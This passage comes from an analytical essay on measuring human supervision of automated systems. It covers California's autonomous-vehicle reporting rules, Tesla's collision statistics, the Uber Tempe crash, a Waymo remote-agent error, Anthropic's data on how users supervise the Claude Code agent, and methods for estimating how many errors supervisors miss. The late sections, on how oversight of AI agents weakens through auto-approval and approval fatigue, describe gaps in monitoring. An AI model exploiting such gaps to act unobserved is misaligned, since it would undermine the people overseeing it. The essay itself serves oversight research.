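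Counting every precautionary takeover could also encourage companies to tell their drivers to wait longer before taking over, as targets for keeping takeovers low can. Leaving precautionary takeovers out of the headline figure removes that pressure, and companies can still record them.

### What the new measures capture

The main replacements are as follows, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the definitions in the Assembly's paper.

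| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver; deployed Level 3 cars, which can ask a person to take over |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in an active lane and someone must retrieve or drive it | Driverless tests and driverless services |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | All tests, but not deployed services |
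| Miles travelled | Distance in autonomous mode during tests, and distance driven in deployment | Tests and deployed services |

Companies must also report collisions under every type of permit. Since July 2026, police can issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars. Monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports from deployed services were due by September 30.

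The largest gain is that commercial services now have to report. When a Waymo car with a passenger blocks a street until somebody comes to move it, the DMV should learn of it from the company, instead of relying on news reports and social media as it did before. Immobilization reports also contain facts that are fairly easy to check, such as how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

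Some research supports using hard braking to assess driving. The California DMV cites studies that place the useful threshold at around half the acceleration of gravity, or about 5 metres per second squared. One found that 0.47 times gravity was best for identifying problematic drivers. But those studies were of human drivers, and a self-driving car may brake hard for different reasons. Stopping suddenly is good driving when a child runs into the road, but doing so for a plastic bag could cause a rear-end collision. Companies must report what kind of object the car braked for, which should help distinguish necessary stops from unnecessary ones.

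### What the new measures lose

Precautionary takeovers have disappeared from the public record. Suppose a test car approaches a cyclist without slowing, and the driver brakes rather than wait to see whether the car will. Under the old definition, the company would probably have had to report this, since safety arguably required the takeover. Under the new one, it must report the takeover only if a malfunction or degraded performance prompted it. If every sensor and program worked as designed but the software misjudged the gap, companies might differ on whether that was a system failure.

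SFMTA makes this criticism in *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025). The agency did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagements, but it called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. It asked to see the reporting templates, which were supposed to make companies' answers consistent but had not been released by the DMV for comment.

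The loss is greater for anyone who wants to know how much a driving system learns from people, because California's data will no longer give even a rough count of the times a person corrected a poor decision when nothing had malfunctioned.

A car that waits for a remote worker's advice and then drives on by itself does not meet the definition of an immobilization, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it. SFMTA warned that a car might wait 10, 20 or even 30 minutes without its company considering it unable to continue. When a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put traffic signals out, Waymo cars stopped in the road and eventually completed their trips. The California State Assembly presents this as an example of immobilization, but the definition, read literally, would exclude every car that later moved off by itself. The companies also decline to publish how often they give remote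 advice, so the public still has no measure of it.

The braking rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes most of the streets where the cars began operating. SFMTA points out that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from motorways, although more automated driving has taken place there than anywhere else in California. Pedestrians and cyclists can die in collisions well below that speed, and SFMTA suggested including any hard braking that involves a person outside a car. The DMV set the threshold to avoid collecting harmless events, and argued that unexpected braking is more dangerous on faster roads.

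Companies report mileage only as a statewide total, which makes all of these counts harder to use. San Francisco had asked for miles by county and large city so that the state could compare rates between places. If a company reports ten immobilizations in San Francisco and ten elsewhere, nobody can tell which place has the higher rate without knowing how far its cars drove in each.

### Tesla's two kinds of statistics

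None of these rules apply to Tesla's customers, because their cars have only driver assistance. Two imperfect substitutes are the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers record their drives and mark some of their takeovers as critical, and Tesla's own statistics, which count collisions.

The volunteers choose whether to take part, which drives to record and what to call critical. Small differences in these choices can greatly change the reported average. Suppose Tesla owners make 100,000 drives of 10 miles each, and 1,000 of those drives include one critical takeover. The true average is then 1,000 miles per critical takeover. If owners record 2% of their uneventful drives, the reported average depends on how often they record drives with a critical takeover, as the table shows.

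| Share of critical drives recorded | Recorded miles | Recorded critical takeovers | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (frights get recorded more) | 20,800 | 100 | 208 miles |
| 2% (no difference) | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 miles |
| 1% (enthusiasts overlook them) | 19,900 | 10 | 1,990 miles |

The same cars could therefore appear almost five times worse than they are, or twice as good. Adding volunteers with the same habits would not correct this. Changes over time are somewhat more trustworthy, as long as the same people keep recording in the same way, but a new software version may attract different drivers.

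Tesla publishes the distance its cars travel per collision, comparing cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with Teslas driven manually. Tesla considers this the most direct comparison because both groups belong to the same fleet and record data with the same system. It also estimates a national average by dividing all miles driven in the United States by a federal estimate of the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing.

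Collisions are easier to define than takeovers, and counting them doesn't depend on whether drivers bother to report uneventful days. Tesla acknowledges some weaknesses in its collision statistics. Federal mileage and crash data don't separate motorways from other roads the way Tesla's data do, so Tesla assumes that national rates differ between road types in the same proportion as the rates for manually driven Teslas. It also estimates the national number of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major ones in its own fleet. That ratio may not apply to older cars without automatic braking, because automatic braking can turn a major collision into a minor one. Tesla still calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable", mainly because of its comparison between miles driven with and without the system in its own fleet. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, so the two groups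 of miles may differ in difficulty.

The more serious problem for judging the machine alone is that these statistics count collisions the driver prevented as if the machine had avoided them. Suppose cars using the system travel 10 million miles and have two collisions, while their drivers prevent another 18 by taking over. Tesla would report one collision per 5 million miles, which is the right figure for deciding whether to use the system under supervision. Deciding whether to remove the driver requires the rate without those takeovers, which would be one collision per 500,000 miles.

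The volunteers' takeover records don't come from a reliable sample, and Tesla, which has data from its whole fleet, publishes only collisions. Tesla already tracks interventions and asks drivers for their reasons, so it could presumably publish the fleet's takeover rate by software version and reason.

### What a useful takeover record would contain

Two Californian proposals already contain much of what a better disengagement record needs. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3061* (2024), which the governor vetoed, would have applied to both test cars and commercial services, and defined a disengagement to include any case in which "a human intervention is needed." It would have required the location of each disengagement, a plain-language account of the circumstances, and who or what initiated it. The DMV's 2025 proposal, since abandoned, added the software version, a standard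 list of causes, and what happened afterwards. The table combines these with a few entries that neither proposal included.

| Entry | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Time, coordinates, type of road and weather | Whether the rate changed because the routes did |
| Vehicle and software version | Whether an update improved the driving |
| Who started the takeover | Whether a person noticed a problem or the system requested help |
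| Reason, with failure, danger, precaution and preference kept apart | How many takeovers followed an error |
| Start and end of human control | Both the number of takeovers and the distance they covered |
| Sensor data from before the takeover, and the person's actions | Whether an independent reviewer agrees with the stated reason |
| Simulated outcome without the takeover | Whether the car might have coped alone |

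The simulated outcome should be recorded with the takeover and never used as a reason to delete it. Remote advice should be recorded similarly, including whether it changed what the vehicle did. Otherwise, a company could appear to eliminate takeovers by moving the helper from the driver's seat to an office.

Each count also needs a matching figure for miles driven. SFCTA asked for miles by area, type of road and time of day. It noted that an earlier draft had counted events over 12 months but miles over an entire permit, so no one could have calculated a rate. When a company or regulator changes a definition, it should report counts under both versions for a while so that readers can see how much of any change in the count comes from the new wording.

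Companies will object that some of this would reveal trade secrets. The vetoed bill let them request redactions if they justified each one, and a regulator could publish rates while keeping sensor recordings confidential. Even a complete record of takeovers would omit errors that the human missed, so companies should also have a random sample of uninterrupted drives reviewed by people who don't answer to the team whose figures they are checking.

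## What takeover rates say about the quality of supervision

A low takeover rate can mean that a machine makes few errors, or that the person supervising it misses many of them. The count depends on both:

takeovers = errors × detection rate + unnecessary takeovers

The detection rate is again the share of errors at which the supervisor steps in. An unnecessary takeover is one made when the system has made no error. The two cars below have the same number of takeovers per 1,000 miles.

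| Per 1,000 miles | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |
| Takeovers at errors | 9 | 9 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 1 | 1 |
| All takeovers | 10 | 10 |
| Missed errors | 1 | 21 |

Someone who knows only that each car had ten takeovers cannot tell them apart, although Car B leaves 21 times as many errors uncorrected.

Trends in takeovers are just as ambiguous. If Car A's supervisor becomes less attentive and the detection rate falls from 90% to 40%, takeovers drop from ten to five and missed errors rise from one to six. The company could report that takeovers had halved, although the car's driving had not changed.

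### Why supervisors miss more as machines fail less

The errors and the detection rate also affect each other. Koopman (2019), a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues that supervisors become less reliable as the machine fails less often, because they have less reason to stay alert. The most dangerous stage may therefore be in the middle of development, when the car still fails too often to be safe alone but too rarely to hold anyone's attention. Koopman calls this the "valley of degraded supervision" and illustrates it with hypothetical curves. The numbers here are also invented:

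| Stage | Errors per 1,000 miles | Detection rate | Takeovers at errors | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| Middle | 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| Late | 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

From the early stage to the middle one, errors fall by 75%, but the share that the supervisor misses rises from 5% to 40%. As a result, takeovers fall by 84% while missed errors double. Koopman concludes that developers should supervise their test drivers more strictly as a car leaves the early stage, when they might relax because takeovers are falling.

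Laboratory evidence supports part of this argument. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel while software monitored four gauges for faults. In every ten-minute block, 16 faults appeared at unpredictable times. The software corrected most of them, and participants had ten seconds to catch each of the others. Participants knew the software was not completely reliable.

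For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults caught for half of these people and nine for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the group with changing reliability caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the group with constant reliability caught a much smaller share. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without the software. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* describes the same design with 40 people and also reports much worse detection when reliability was constant.

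However, people in the constant group did about equally badly whether the software caught 56% of the faults or 87.5%. The experiment therefore shows that automation makes people less watchful when its reliability stays constant, but not that higher reliability does so. Even the better software missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas a mature test car might run for days without an error. Parasuraman and colleagues suspect that the problem would persist at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test this.

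Other research does link automation's reliability to how well people detect its failures. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that researchers use the term "complacency" to explain why people miss more failures when automation becomes more reliable. It adds that staying vigilant is hard mental work, which helps explain why performance declines over a long watch, and that passive monitoring can be boring.

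Studies of drivers also find that attention declines with automation, but they suggest that the decline is not inevitable. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reviews several in which people looked away from the road more, and did more unrelated things, when the car did some of the driving. They were less distracted when traffic or visibility got worse. A meta-study in the review found that drivers who were told or motivated to watch the traffic understood the situation better than people driving manually, because they did not have to steer.

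Attention also differs between people, as *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) points out, so a fleet's average can hide a dangerous supervisor. Suppose ten drivers each face 100 errors. Nine catch 95 each, and the tenth catches 20. The overall detection rate is 87.5%, but the tenth driver accounts for 80 of the 125 missed errors.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

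On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake during the first second of an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the operator during that second. The company relied on the operator to notice the danger and act.

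The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance down began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

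Her record gave no sign of this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted her that it was leaving autonomous mode, and she took control three seconds later. This shows only that she reacted to an alarm, though in a takeover log it looks like a prompt response. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

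Uber had better evidence, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. But it seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. Because it did not choose most of the recordings at random, the 18 cases are weak evidence of how many others were doing the same. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's recordings before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

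Random checks would have taken little effort. On the crash trip, the chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen moments showed her looking down was 1 − 0.66¹⁰, or about 98%. One such image would have been weak evidence, because operators also had a tablet to look at, but three or four out of ten would have justified watching the video.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It also reviewed research from aviation, air traffic control and industry, and concluded that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that these conclusions are inconsistent, because if so many uneventful trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, the board should not have listed the operator's failure first.

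Green's objection is a fair criticism of Uber's design, because a company that relies on a person to brake in an emergency should plan for that person's inattention. But "inevitable" is too strong. Attention may drift unintentionally, but streaming a show throughout a test drive is a choice. Because the crash involved a single operator, it is weak evidence about how quickly attention usually declines. It is much better evidence that a supervisor can stop supervising for long periods without it showing in the takeover statistics.

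After the crash, Uber went back to having two operators in each car. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

Even an attentive supervisor can give the wrong input. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered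 "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has established this sequence of events but not the probable cause. Its account does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, what the agent could see, or why the car accepted the answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks especially likely, because Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas agents, and its typical delay of 150 milliseconds to US centres is far too short to matter while a bus stands still with its stop arms out. An unusual network fault remains possible. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

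Waymo had already updated the software of 3,067 cars in a December 2025 recall because its cars had illegally passed school buses. It said then that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, and it declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). But making cars better at stopping would not have prevented the January 12 incident, because the car did stop. The NTSB is also investigating other cases, including one on March 25 described in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. A single confirmed mistake is not enough to establish how often remote agents are wrong.

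The case also shows the limits of the companies' assurance that a car would reject dangerous advice. A car can easily reject a suggested path that runs through a wall, because it can see the wall. It has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. One safeguard is to combine the answer with the car's own estimate. Suppose the car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

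(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That probability is still far too high for the car to drive past a school bus, so it should wait or ask a second agent. If the car was only 50% sure at first, a "No" lowers the probability to 2%.

A count of remote requests would include this session as help, although the car had stopped correctly and the human's input led it to commit a violation. The detection rate does not cover this kind of failure either, because the car itself requested input. Judging supervision therefore also requires an accuracy rate, the share of human inputs that were correct.

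### How people supervise a coding agent

Software agents produce much more data on supervision than cars do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code, an agent that edits programmers' files and runs commands. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt if they don't like what they see.

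Experienced users approved everything automatically more often, and they also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. More experienced users interrupted about 9%.

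These trends are compatible because approving steps and interrupting the agent can replace each other. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run can stop it only by interrupting.

This substitution could explain the whole increase only if the two ways of working differ a great deal. Suppose users interrupt a fraction x of turns when they approve each step and y when approval is automatic, whatever their experience, and all sessions have the same number of turns. Then

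0.8x + 0.2y = 5% and 0.6x + 0.4y = 9%

which gives x = 1% and y = 21%. If the actual gap is smaller, something else also made experienced users interrupt more. Anthropic mentions that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

#### Better or worse supervision

Anthropic reads the figures as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent and may have learned when their help is needed. On this view, they have stopped watching harmless steps closely and focus on the important ones. Anthropic therefore advises against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and argues that people should instead be able to intervene effectively.

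A more sceptical reader can point out that the share of sessions without any manual approval doubled, while users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often. If they look at the screen less, they may interrupt only when a problem becomes obvious, and the agent may already have built a good deal of work on a mistake by then.

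The value of the approvals they gave up is also in doubt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. That is evidence of poor supervision among people who approve every step, but it also means that switching to automatic approval may lose little. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests. Their supervision is perfect if 7% of the requested actions are bad and they refuse exactly those, but if 20% are bad, they are letting through at least 13 of every 20 bad actions.

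The reasons for interrupting do not establish how good the supervision is. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. This last group would count as unnecessary takeovers in the equation above, since the agent had made no error. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

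The comparison between new and experienced users is also limited to people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. If so, the figures partly reflect who keeps using the tool rather than what people learn from it.

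Data from Anthropic's staff is somewhat better evidence. From August to December 2025, their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more plausible that interventions fell because the agent improved. But a model judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could have missed any hidden faults that the staff missed.

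Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. The same pattern of fewer approvals and more interruptions might be riskier in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Even for software, choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many of the agent's errors users catch when they approve each action, and how many they catch when they let it run and interrupt as needed.

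### Measuring the detection rate

#### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure detection is to introduce errors on purpose and count how many the supervisor catches. If a supervisor catches 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%. With only 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

That estimate lets a company work out how many errors its supervisors miss. Suppose a car has nine necessary takeovers per 1,000 miles. If the supervisor catches 80% of errors, the car made 9 / 0.8 = 11.25 errors over that distance, and the supervisor missed 2.25 of them. Across the confidence interval, the number of missed errors ranges from about 1.1 to 4.4, so a company that wants a precise figure needs several hundred tests. The company should also include stretches without planted errors, because a supervisor who takes over constantly would catch every planted error.

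The 80% applies only to errors like the planted ones. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had software take over one of three tasks and make occasional small mistakes, which they asked participants to note and report later. Participants noted 50% of the mistakes in tracking a target, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in managing fuel. A test with only tracking mistakes would have made the supervision look twice as good as a test with only fuel mistakes. Developers also cannot plant kinds of errors they have not thought of.

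People may also be more alert during a test. Uber's training included a closed course with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed this training, but that did not show how she would behave on her 73rd trip around the same loop. Unannounced tests during ordinary work would be more realistic, but nobody can responsibly make a car swerve towards a cyclist to see whether the driver notices. Supervision of remote advice and coding is easier to test this way. A company can slip recorded scenes with known answers into a remote agent's queue, or insert a flawed edit into a copy of a program and remove it before release. Frequent tests might also improve attention, but then the measured rate would no longer apply if the tests stopped.

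#### Reviewing stretches without takeovers

Reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted recordings, which an earlier section described as a way to find training data, also gives an estimate of detection. Suppose supervisors caught 90 errors in a month. Reviewers watch a random tenth of the time without takeovers and find six more, which suggests about 60 missed errors in total. The detection rate is then

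90 / (90 + 60) = 60%

This method uses real errors from ordinary work, but its estimate is rough because missed errors are rare. At 95% confidence, a count of six is compatible with an average between 2.2 and 13.1, which puts the detection rate between 41% and 80%.

Reviewers also miss errors, which makes the supervisors look better than they are. Comparing the errors found by two reviewers gives an estimate of how many they missed. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about five. This assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

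Filming the supervisor takes less work than reviewing recordings of the road, but it measures attention instead of detection. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that compares sensor data about the driver with the objects around the car to judge whether the driver is attending to what matters for safety. The system does not account for fatigue or drowsiness, so it could miss that a tired driver is looking at a pedestrian but will react too late.

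#### Simulating what would have happened

Simulation can help estimate the last term in the equation, the unnecessary takeovers. If replays without the human's action suggest that the car would have avoided harm in one case out of ten, then one takeover in ten was unnecessary, at least by this definition. Simulating takeovers cannot reveal errors that the human missed, because the simulations start only from moments when somebody stepped in.

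The simulator's assumptions about other people matter too. After the Tempe crash, Volvo, which made the car, simulated what its own emergency braking would have done. Uber had turned that system off during autonomous driving, partly to avoid interference between the two companies' radars. Volvo tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

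Those results assume that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the video, she looks towards the car about a second before the impact, and a person who sees a car braking hard might stop or run. The NTSB could compare the simulation with a physical test, in which a research group drove the same model of car at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Few takeovers will get that much scrutiny, so most judgments that a takeover was unnecessary will rely on the simulator alone.
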